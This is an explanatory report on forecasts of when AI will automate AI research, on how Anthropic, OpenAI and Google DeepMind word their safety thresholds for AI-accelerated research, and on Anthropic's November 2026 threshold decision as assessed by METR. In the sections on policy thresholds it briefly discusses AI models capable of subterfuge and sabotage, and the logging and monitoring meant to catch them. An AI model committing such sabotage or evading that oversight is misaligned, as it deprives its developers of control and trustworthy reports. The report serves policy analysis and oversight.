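The revenue method relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much an AI company would be earning just after building an AC. They assume revenue is now growing five- to sevenfold a year, below Anthropic's recent tenfold rate. If their guess at the revenue were ten times too low, AC would come 14 to 17 months later than they expect.

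In August all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs without working out the results, so he was struck by the agreement and became slightly more confident. A fourth check, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), also gave similar dates. It found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace predicted in the scenario, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to 75%. At 75%, AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

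The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Kokotajlo guessed the inputs to all three, so a general feeling that coding is nearly automated could have influenced them all. The group concedes that it may have leaned towards its existing views without noticing. Lifland had also seen the simple model's results before choosing inputs for the uplift method. After estimating how much effective compute is required, all three methods use the same projection of how fast it will grow. If chips or staff grow more slowly than projected, all three dates will be too early. Halstead noted in August that these projections were rough and hadn't changed since December.

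Within three months, new evidence had surprised all the forecasters. Lifland and colleagues took METR's findings to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group's, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They then tried several new ways to date SAR:

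| Method in November 2026 | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing uplift from each point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only simulations with a 1.7x acceleration in November | February 2027 |

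Most of these dates fall in 2027, but again the methods aren't independent. Nearly all rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, so they could all be wrong if one company is unusual or its measurements are off. The last method's date also depends on how much AI had already accelerated research. When the forecasters kept only the simulations that also had an acceleration of 1.2x in May, the date for SAR became later, because AI's effect had grown more slowly in those simulations.

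All the group's dates since August assume that AI companies go as fast as technically feasible. Suppose there is a 50% chance of AC by a given date without a deliberate slowdown, a 30% chance of a slowdown, and no chance of AC by then if one happens. The overall chance is then 35%, so the real-world median is later than the published one. This matters because Lifland and colleagues are calling for a pause or a substantial slowdown. If governments or companies took that advice and SAR didn't arrive in 2027, that wouldn't make the forecast wrong.

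### Do faster coders make faster research?

An AC could speed up research much less than it speeds up coding. If a project spends half its time on coding and half on waiting for experiments to run, AI that makes the coding 20 times faster makes the whole project only 1.9 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double its speed. A company might reach AC and find that its research speed is now limited by its supply of chips.

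Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff reply that better research taste gets more from each experiment, and that a company with almost unlimited AI labour could turn to research that needs fewer chips. They can also point to METR's report on Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) This is some evidence against an immediate limit, but weaker evidence about what happens once coding takes almost no effort, because no company has reached that point.

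Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. If Anthropic did so, some of the acceleration credited to AI came from the extra chips. In a model that Tadepalli takes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling this computing power relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps no more than before. Tadepalli expects chips to explain roughly as much of Anthropic's acceleration as AI labour does.

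The evidence that AI has greatly increased researchers' productivity is also disputed. In informal polls that METR describes, Anthropic staff reported that AI had sped up their own work by up to 12x in October 2026. If coding had sped up by the same factor, the simple model would put AC about four months away. Tadepalli thinks such answers are far too high, and calculates that a true speed-up of 7x would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models.

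Tadepalli reports that OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the best current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply a speed-up of about 1.3x, enough to make overall progress only 10–12% faster. But the 1.3x is relative to GPT-5.2, so it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. If GPT-5.2 made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, the total speed-up would be nearly 2x.

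Questions like OpenAI's are also closer to the definition of AC than any benchmark, since AC is defined by a trade-off. A company could ask its managers every few months how many of their software engineers they would give up to keep using AI for coding. The answers would still be opinions, but about the milestone itself rather than a proxy for it.

Research taste is harder to measure. Halstead cites early results from the company P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, though on tasks with checkable answers. Halstead takes this as a sign that AC might be near too. But much of a lead researcher's job is to choose a direction before anyone can know whether it will work, and when METR's staff asked AI to design tests, they found none of them useful. AI could therefore do well on P-Zero's tasks and still need people to set the direction of research.

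### From AI research to everything else

Even people who accept that AI research is speeding up disagree widely about the final step. Cotra (2026) observes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and expects a broader superintelligence to follow quickly. In April, the AI Futures Project noted that some researchers at AI companies expected automated research sooner than the project did, while many other researchers expected it later.

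Tadepalli accepts that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but doubts that TED-AI will soon follow. People who expect a long wait often think AI will lack data from fields outside AI research, such as records of how good managers handle a dispute. A faster research team can't download data that nobody has collected. METR measured progress in AI research at one company, so its findings are good evidence that SAR is nearer but much weaker evidence about how long TED-AI will take after that. They shouldn't change the minds of people who expect that wait to be long.

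The same problem arises even within AI research, because AI can become much better at coding than at the other skills research requires. Greenblatt predicted in a forecast for Redwood Research that AI would complete some years-long software tasks by the end of 2026, but put the chance of fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%.

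## How AI companies define the thresholds in their safety policies

AI companies' safety policies include milestones similar to those forecasters use, but changing the wording of a policy can change which precautions a company has to take. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, because models that improved very quickly might become dangerous before anyone had prepared. The companies chose different comparators and baselines, so the same progress could cross one company's threshold and fall well short of another's. They also attached different consequences to crossing a threshold.

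### Anthropic's current threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets a threshold for automated research. The threshold covers AI that could replace or "dramatically accelerate" large, top-tier teams of researchers in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now, Anthropic tests for this ability only in AI research, because it finds that easier to assess and thinks that fast enough progress in AI would soon bring on the dangers in the other fields.

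Either of two findings would put Anthropic over the threshold. One is that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

1. AI's overall capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI.
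2. That pace is also at least twice the fastest that Anthropic saw, over three or more generations of models, before AI contributed much to research.
3. Automated research plausibly explains much of the doubling (rather than extra staff or chips, for example), and progress will probably accelerate further if the trend continues.

To explain "twice as fast", Anthropic gives an example in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Twice the normal pace means two years' progress in one, or 81-fold growth. If training compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. AI that speeds up only algorithmic progress must therefore triple its pace to double the pace of progress overall.

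Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final judgement. Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop training. The company plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for signs of trouble, test its models' alignment systematically, fund unconventional research on security, and publish Risk Reports that at least one independent expert reviews.

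Anthropic no longer has a threshold for the length of task that AI can finish alone. Its closest threshold is the one for misaligned AI, which covers AI with at least "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". The threshold also requires that people rely on the AI heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, so that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. A company could therefore cross this threshold by giving an existing model more access.

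### How Anthropic's definition changed

Anthropic has changed what triggers extra precautions several times since 2023. The last column of the table below compares each version with the one above it.

| Version | Trigger | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | AI can replicate and adapt without human help | |
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI can significantly advance AI development; autonomy becomes a checkpoint | Later for autonomy, new for research |
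| 2.1, March 2025 | AI can automate an entry-level researcher, with a higher level for doubled progress | Little change, since it separated two existing levels |
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI can double the pace of progress | Later |
| 3.1, April 2026 | AI doubles the pace of aggregate progress, or can replace all research staff | Later on one reading of 3.0, but earlier if AI can replace the staff first |
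| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but the pace must also be twice the fastest earlier one | Later or unchanged |

Under the first version of its policy, Anthropic tested for autonomy with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and a model that reached the threshold would have needed stronger safeguards. In the second version, Anthropic made the same range a checkpoint that called for more testing and faster preparation. It had concluded that the abilities it originally had in mind didn't need the stronger safeguards.

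The checkpoint did not specify a success rate. On METR's tests, GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on two-hour tasks in 2025, but no model reached 80% on such tasks until Mythos Preview in spring 2026. The checkpoint's range of task lengths, two to eight hours, is also wide. If time horizons double every four months, a model that can do eight-hour tasks arrives eight months after one that can do two-hour tasks.

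In the second version, Anthropic also dropped a safety buffer because nobody could yet predict a model's abilities precisely enough to know how large the buffer should be. It had previously aimed to design tests that would show warning signs well before a model reached the threshold, with a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic later estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. At that rate, a sixfold buffer gives about six months' warning.

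In version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model reached the lower research threshold if it could "fully automate" the job of a remote junior researcher at Anthropic. A company could try to check this by giving AI a junior researcher's assignments for a few months. If a model met the threshold, Anthropic had to protect it against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. It also had to explain in writing what harm the model might do if it had the wrong goals, and how Anthropic had reduced that risk to an acceptable level.

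On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet this threshold. But it added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

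Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which had no threshold for an entry-level researcher. The remaining research threshold was for a model that could "compress two years" of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018–2024, into one. This was close to the higher threshold in the 2025 policy, which Anthropic had described as roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute within a year (two years of 35-fold growth is about 1,200-fold).

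The removal probably delayed the trigger by less than a year, because Opus 4.6 was still below the lower threshold in February and Anthropic decided in the autumn that it had met the higher one. The removal also made less practical difference than the wording suggests, because Anthropic had already introduced the stronger security for its most capable models in May 2025 and was already writing the sabotage reports. Version 3.0 moved the analysis of misaligned models to a separate threshold for sabotage, which later became the threshold for misaligned AI.

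### Progress or productivity?

"Compress two years of progress" could mean that AI doubles the pace at which models improve, or that it doubles the productivity of the people who improve them. In version 3.1 of its safety policy, Anthropic specified that it meant the pace at which AI's aggregate capabilities improve, and noted that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double its results.

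Anthropic described this as a clarification that didn't significantly change the policy, but it moved the trigger later for anyone who had read version 3.0 the other way. In Anthropic's example, AI has to triple the pace of algorithmic progress, so researchers would need to be three times as productive, rather than twice, even if they never had to wait for chips. Subtracting 1 from each multiplier, as was done earlier for uplift, turns the increase from 2x to 3x into an increase from 1 to 2, which is one doubling. At the five-month doubling time that Kokotajlo assumed for coding, this would delay the trigger by five months. The delay would be longer if a shortage of chips slowed the research.

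Version 3.1 also replaced the fixed baseline, the pace of progress in 2018–2024, with the pace that Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI. Nobody can observe this new baseline, because no leading company still does its research without AI. Estimates of the old baseline were rough, but it described progress that had already happened. The change could have raised or lowered the trigger, depending on whether progress without AI would now be faster or slower than it was in 2018–2024.

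Version 3.1 also added the rule that Anthropic crosses the threshold if its models could replace all its research staff, whether or not progress has doubled. This rule could make Anthropic cross the threshold earlier, but not later. It covers the case in which AI could do all the research but a shortage of chips kept progress slow.

Anthropic changed the test of doubled progress again in July, after a discussion about what would happen if AI helped a lot but progress didn't get any faster. Suppose AI's capabilities rose by at most 10 points a year before AI helped with research, and would now rise by only 6 without its help because new ideas have become harder to find. Version 3.1 required double the current pace without AI, or 12 points a year, while version 3.4 requires double the earlier peak, or 20. If the pace doubled every year, the new condition would be met about nine months later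 than the old one.

With progress at 14 points a year, AI would be responsible for more than half of all improvement, but the company would still be below the current threshold. Anthropic argues that the difficulties that slowed progress might keep offsetting AI's growing help, so progress might never accelerate sharply. It wants the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement" and admits that this has been hard to define. The July wording fits that purpose better than the April wording, but it is a worse measure of how much a company depends on AI for its research. That dependence affects the risk of sabotage even when progress is steady.

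### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 2025, has two levels for what OpenAI calls AI self-improvement. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

A model reaches the High level for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI then has to strengthen its security, mainly to protect the model. It also treats the High level as a warning that the larger investments in safety and security need to be well under way. In the other two areas that the framework tracks, cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons, a High rating also requires safeguards against misuse before release.

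The Critical level is for fully automated AI research, and a model can reach it in two ways:

- The model is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". OpenAI calls this the leading indicator, since it could come before any visible acceleration.
- The model brings about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI calls this the lagging indicator. Its example is the step from its o1 model to o3, sped up to four weeks.

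OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. This is much stricter than anything Anthropic requires of itself at its own threshold, but OpenAI's threshold is also much higher, at five times the normal pace of progress rather than twice. If the pace doubled every year, a company would reach OpenAI's figure about 16 months (1.3 doublings) after Anthropic's, assuming the same baseline.

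Neither of OpenAI's levels has a cost limit. A superhuman research agent that cost a hundred times as much as a scientist could therefore reach the Critical level, but it wouldn't meet Anthropic's threshold for replacing staff. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards to use. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the process.

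OpenAI doesn't set a separate threshold for autonomy either. In 2025 it split up the framework's original Model Autonomy category. It now tracks self-improvement, and lists long-range autonomy and the ability to replicate as subjects for research because it thinks these dangers aren't yet well enough understood. But OpenAI still has to report on its safeguards against misalignment if a model can carry out a long series of harmful actions without direction and also has a High or Critical rating in a tracked area.

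On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first model rated High for self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, fell below that level. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits OpenAI for admitting that Astra qualified and notes that the company increased its monitoring and checked the model's alignment, but doubts that these steps would be enough when they mattered most. OpenAI called Astra the first High-rated model to be deployed externally, which leaves open whether it had used another one internally.

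The staff survey that Tadepalli reported allows a rough comparison with the High level. The median OpenAI researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to upgrade from GPT-5.2 to the best current AI. If 60 people with the new AI are worth 100 with the old, the upgrade is equivalent to adding two colleagues for every three people. The High level is equivalent to adding an assistant for every researcher, or three for every three, but GPT-5.2 had presumably already made some difference since 2024, which the survey doesn't count. The survey is therefore consistent with a High rating.

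OpenAI has not rated any released model Critical for self-improvement, but in September 2026 its *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was Critical for cybersecurity. In both areas, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until adequate safeguards exist. OpenAI concluded that it had adequate safeguards for Astra and released the model within days. A Critical rating can therefore lead to a long halt or to none, depending on how prepared the company is and how strictly it judges its own safeguards.

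### Google DeepMind's two levels

In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind set one level for accelerating AI research and another for automating it. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than it was historically. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost.

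The acceleration level is the vaguest of the companies' main thresholds, because it has neither a number nor a precise baseline period. "Substantially faster" could reasonably mean 30% faster or three times as fast. The automation level is clearer about what AI is compared with, but the word "any" is ambiguous. If AI must be able to replace every team, the level is close to Anthropic's rule about its whole research staff. If replacing one team is enough, AI could reach the level much sooner, since some teams do far more routine work than others.

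Google DeepMind's cost limit is also stricter than Anthropic's, but at the rate of decline that Roodman and Bye estimated, prices would fall from one limit to the other in only about seven and a half months.

A model that reaches either level calls for better protection against theft. Google DeepMind also has to argue that the risks are acceptable before it releases the model or uses it on a large scale internally, and its own governance bodies make the decision.

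### One company under three policies

The table applies each company's rules to a hypothetical AI company. At that company, AI writes nearly all the code and researchers work three times as fast as they did in 2024, but people still choose which problems to work on and which results to pursue.

| Threshold | Does the company cross it? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: replacing all research staff | No | People still set the direction |
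| Anthropic: doubled progress | Probably not | Progress overall is likely to be less than twice as fast |
| Anthropic: misaligned AI | Probably | AI writes the code that shapes its successors |
| OpenAI: High | Probably | Tripled speed is worth more than one assistant each |
| OpenAI: Critical | No | People still set the direction, and progress isn't five times as fast |
| Google DeepMind: acceleration | Unclear | "Substantially" has no number |
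| Google DeepMind: automation | No, if AI must replace every team | People still set the direction |

The case in the second row is the closest to the threshold. If tripling the researchers' speed also triples algorithmic progress, the company's effective compute grows 81-fold a year in Anthropic's example, which is exactly double the normal pace. But researchers who finish their code sooner still have to wait for experiments to run. If algorithms improve only twice as fast, effective compute grows 27-fold, or one and a half times the normal pace, and the company falls short. The company could therefore know exactly how fast its researchers work and still be unsure whether it has reached the threshold.

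Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the same company would probably have crossed the lower research threshold, since an entry-level researcher writes code and runs experiments that someone else has chosen. It would also have crossed the threshold in version 3.0 under the productivity reading. So between May 2025 and July 2026, the answer to whether the company had crossed the threshold could have changed from yes to no, even if its AI and staff stayed the same.

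The three policies also differ in what they would require the company to do. Under OpenAI's framework, it would have to meet the High standard for security. Under Anthropic's, it would report on its models' abilities, their tendency to misbehave and how it monitors them. None of the three policies would clearly require it to stop.

Suppose that AI learns to set the direction of research better than any person, but at eight times the cost of the human staff, and that progress hasn't yet doubled. The company crosses OpenAI's Critical level immediately, because that level has no cost limit. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the company crosses Anthropic's threshold two months later, when the cost has dropped to five times that of the staff, and Google DeepMind's automation level after nearly ten months. Critical is crossed first here, although it was one of the furthest thresholds from being crossed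 in the original example. Ranking the three policies from strict to lenient therefore requires a forecast of which abilities and costs will improve first.

### Company plans and industry recommendations

Before version 3.0, Anthropic promised in its policy not to train or release a model without the safeguards that the model's abilities required. The 2025 version already had an exception in a footnote, where Anthropic said it might lower its requirements if another company passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

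Version 3.0 built the whole policy around that possibility. For each threshold, one column now lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, and another lists what it thinks every leading company should do. For automated research, Anthropic thinks these companies should make strong arguments that neither the most powerful states nor company insiders, including the chief executive, could use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model has no dangerous goals of its own. Anthropic can't commit to meeting these standards on its own.

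In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic (2026) added in its announcement that one company may be unable to meet some of the higher standards alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that the highest level of security for a model, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

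Anthropic's own commitments are correspondingly weaker. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that at the automated-research threshold, Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in its public Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic says it will grade its progress openly but that the goals aren't hard commitments. It can change them, though it will try not to make them easier just because it has missed them.

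Anthropic still firmly promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model above the automated-research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Both promises depend on knowing what other companies are building in private, and Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information. Neither promise applies if competitors are close behind and one of them is careless, although Anthropic could still choose to pause.

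The split therefore means that less depends on the definition. Under the old policy, a definition that was met too early could have forced Anthropic to stop work, and one that was met too late could have left a dangerous model without protection. Under the new policy, the most definite consequence is that Anthropic must bring in at least one external reviewer if a Risk Report covers a model above the threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers couldn't judge its conclusions.

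### Flexible or rigid thresholds

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. The history of the research threshold supports his concern. Anthropic removed the lower level two weeks after saying it could barely rule that level out, then reworded the remaining one twice in less than five months. It announced and explained each change, and none of the explanations is unreasonable. But a company that can rewrite a threshold as its models approach it isn't bound by it in the way outsiders might have assumed.

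Anthropic replies that fixed thresholds triggered at the wrong time or gave no clear answer. Its original autonomy threshold would have required stronger safeguards for abilities that the company later decided didn't need them. In biology, its models began to pass most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

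Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months. The company found that this led its teams to prioritize the frequency of tests over their quality, so it extended the interval to six months.

Even so, Anthropic counts the original policy's effect on its own staff as a success. The policy detailed the safeguards that a model with dangerous biological knowledge would need, so Anthropic built filters to block harmful requests and had them running by May 2025. The policy left the safeguards for more advanced models largely undefined, and Anthropic rewrote it before having to specify them. This suggests a rigid commitment works best when a company already knows roughly what it will have to build. Automated research is a harder case because nobody has yet shown how to make it safe.

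Debate over a threshold's wording can also distract from what the policy requires when nobody is sure whether a model has crossed it. Under the 2025 policy, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Under the current policy, Anthropic counts as having crossed the research threshold only if it determines that it has. Suppose the company releases a model every two months, and its experts' estimate of the chance that the latest one has crossed the threshold starts at 10% and rises by 10 percentage points with each release. A rule that applies once the chance reaches 10% would take effect ten months before one that applies when the chance exceeds 50%. That delay is longer than any caused by the wording changes in the examples above, even though the definition stays the same.

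Precise numbers don't remove the need for judgement either. OpenAI's "1/5th" is an exact fraction, but someone has to decide which improvements are equivalent to the step from o1 to o3. Training compute, which some laws use as a trigger, is easier to count but is a weaker measure of what a model can do. Anthropic recommends that outside bodies should eventually decide whether a company's safety arguments are good enough. For now, a reviewer may publicly disagree with one of Anthropic's Risk Reports, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. They need the approval of the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust only when their case rests largely on what competitors are doing.

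## Anthropic's 2026 decision on its automated-research threshold

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the automated-research threshold in its safety policy. In August it had said that AI was speeding up its progress by less than the factor of two the threshold requires. On 9 November it had said that its newest model didn't meet the threshold either. These statements are compatible because Anthropic based its November decision on what it expected from future models. The outcome depended on the policy's wording as well as on how fast Anthropic was improving its AI.

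### From "less than a factor of 2" to a crossing

Several of the statements appeared in Anthropic's prospectus, the document in which a company describes its business and risks before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions Anthropic filed. The table lists these versions and the other documents in order.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
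|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's Risk Report, covering the period to 15 July | AI speeds up progress by less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | Prospectus | Anthropic may notice a large acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, and has missed an acceleration before |
| 5 November | Two reports by METR | Progress is about twice as fast as before, and a crossing by 15 July is "plausible" |
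| 9 November | System card (safety documentation) for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold, given what it expects from future models |

The public version of the August report sounded more certain than the private one. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction because its models had reached the top of its best tests.

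*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and calculated that one of its indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

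METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned against this. The review was more favourable than METR's previous one, from May (2026), which found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report's argument didn't account for how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

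The amendment of 10 November contained little new evidence. Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. It removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and said it was still assessing the data and would publish more. Two days later, Zinner found no announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report for policymakers from the same month, still describes Anthropic as a company that may soon meet the definition.

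### METR's evidence

The most detailed public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR worked. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its models for free in the analysis. The team saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models.

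Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. Anthropic would be far short of the threshold at 1.3 and probably well past it at 3.

The main figure that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions varies, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

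The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, which would make its recent gains look larger than they were, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models to the chart makes a lasting increase in pace look more likely. It also raised the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had given in the system card for one of its Haiku models.

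METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration AI had caused.

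Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the redactions. Anthropic told METR that the information could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

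The public evidence that Anthropic's progress has accelerated is fairly strong. The evidence on whether it has accelerated by more or less than a factor of two, which the threshold depends on, is much weaker. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, whereas Anthropic's policy refers to AI's "aggregate capabilities". If models improved twice as fast at mathematics and programming but no faster at judgement, METR's figure could be right and Anthropic could still be below the threshold.

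### "Observe or expect"

The policy has two routes to the threshold, and Anthropic did not use the one for models that could replace its whole research staff. It said in the system card that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to being able to do so. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August, up from under 1% in February, but that people still set the overall direction and approved major decisions, such as releasing a model. In one project, AI agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful job left for people was choosing the direction, which models would also have to do to replace the staff.

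Anthropic therefore relied on the other criterion, a doubling of the pace of progress. The policy counts a doubling that the company will "observe or expect", and Anthropic based its November decision on an expected doubling.

It makes sense to allow expectations because benchmark scores reflect how productive researchers were some months earlier, when they did the work behind the model. Suppose this lag is six months and the extra pace from AI also doubles every six months. When the scores show progress at 1.5 times the normal pace, the actual pace is already twice normal, because the extra 0.5 has doubled to 1. A company that waited for the scores to show twice the normal pace would recognise the crossing six months late.

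But the policy doesn't specify how far ahead the company may look. On the same assumptions, a company that expects to reach twice the normal pace within six months could count itself over the threshold at 1.5 times the normal pace. If it may look a year ahead, 1.25 times is enough, and if it may look two years ahead, about 1.06 times is enough, a speedup too small for METR's methods to detect. Two companies could therefore agree on today's pace and on the forecast but disagree about whether they had crossed the threshold.

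The same wording was in force on 15 July, so Anthropic might have been able to declare a crossing then. If the extra pace doubled every six months, going from 1.97 to 2 would take about eight days. Anthropic was cautious mainly because it thought its estimate was probably too high. By November it had more data and newer models, but it didn't publish the forecasts behind its decision. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the evidence had changed and how much Anthropic had come to rely on the word "expect".

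The two verbs also explain why Anthropic could rule out Mythos 5.2 one day and announce a crossing of the threshold the next. A doubling of pace can only be measured across a series of models. Cotra works at METR but didn't contribute to its investigation or see the unredacted report. Four days before the decision, Cotra went further than Anthropic later did, writing that METR's findings suggested Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, so no forecast was needed.

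### Twice as fast as what?

Cotra's reading compares recent progress with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to research. The policy requires progress to be twice as fast as that, and also twice as fast as Anthropic would expect now without significant help from AI. METR's estimate compares recent progress with the average between March 2024 and October 2025, which is neither of the policy's baselines.

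Doubling the average rate of progress is usually easier than doubling the peak rate. If Anthropic's fastest earlier stretch was 20% above the average, progress at twice the average is only 1.67 times as fast as that stretch. METR warned that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could exaggerate the later increase. AP (2026) used a different baseline, reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but the faster period had already begun a year before METR's report.

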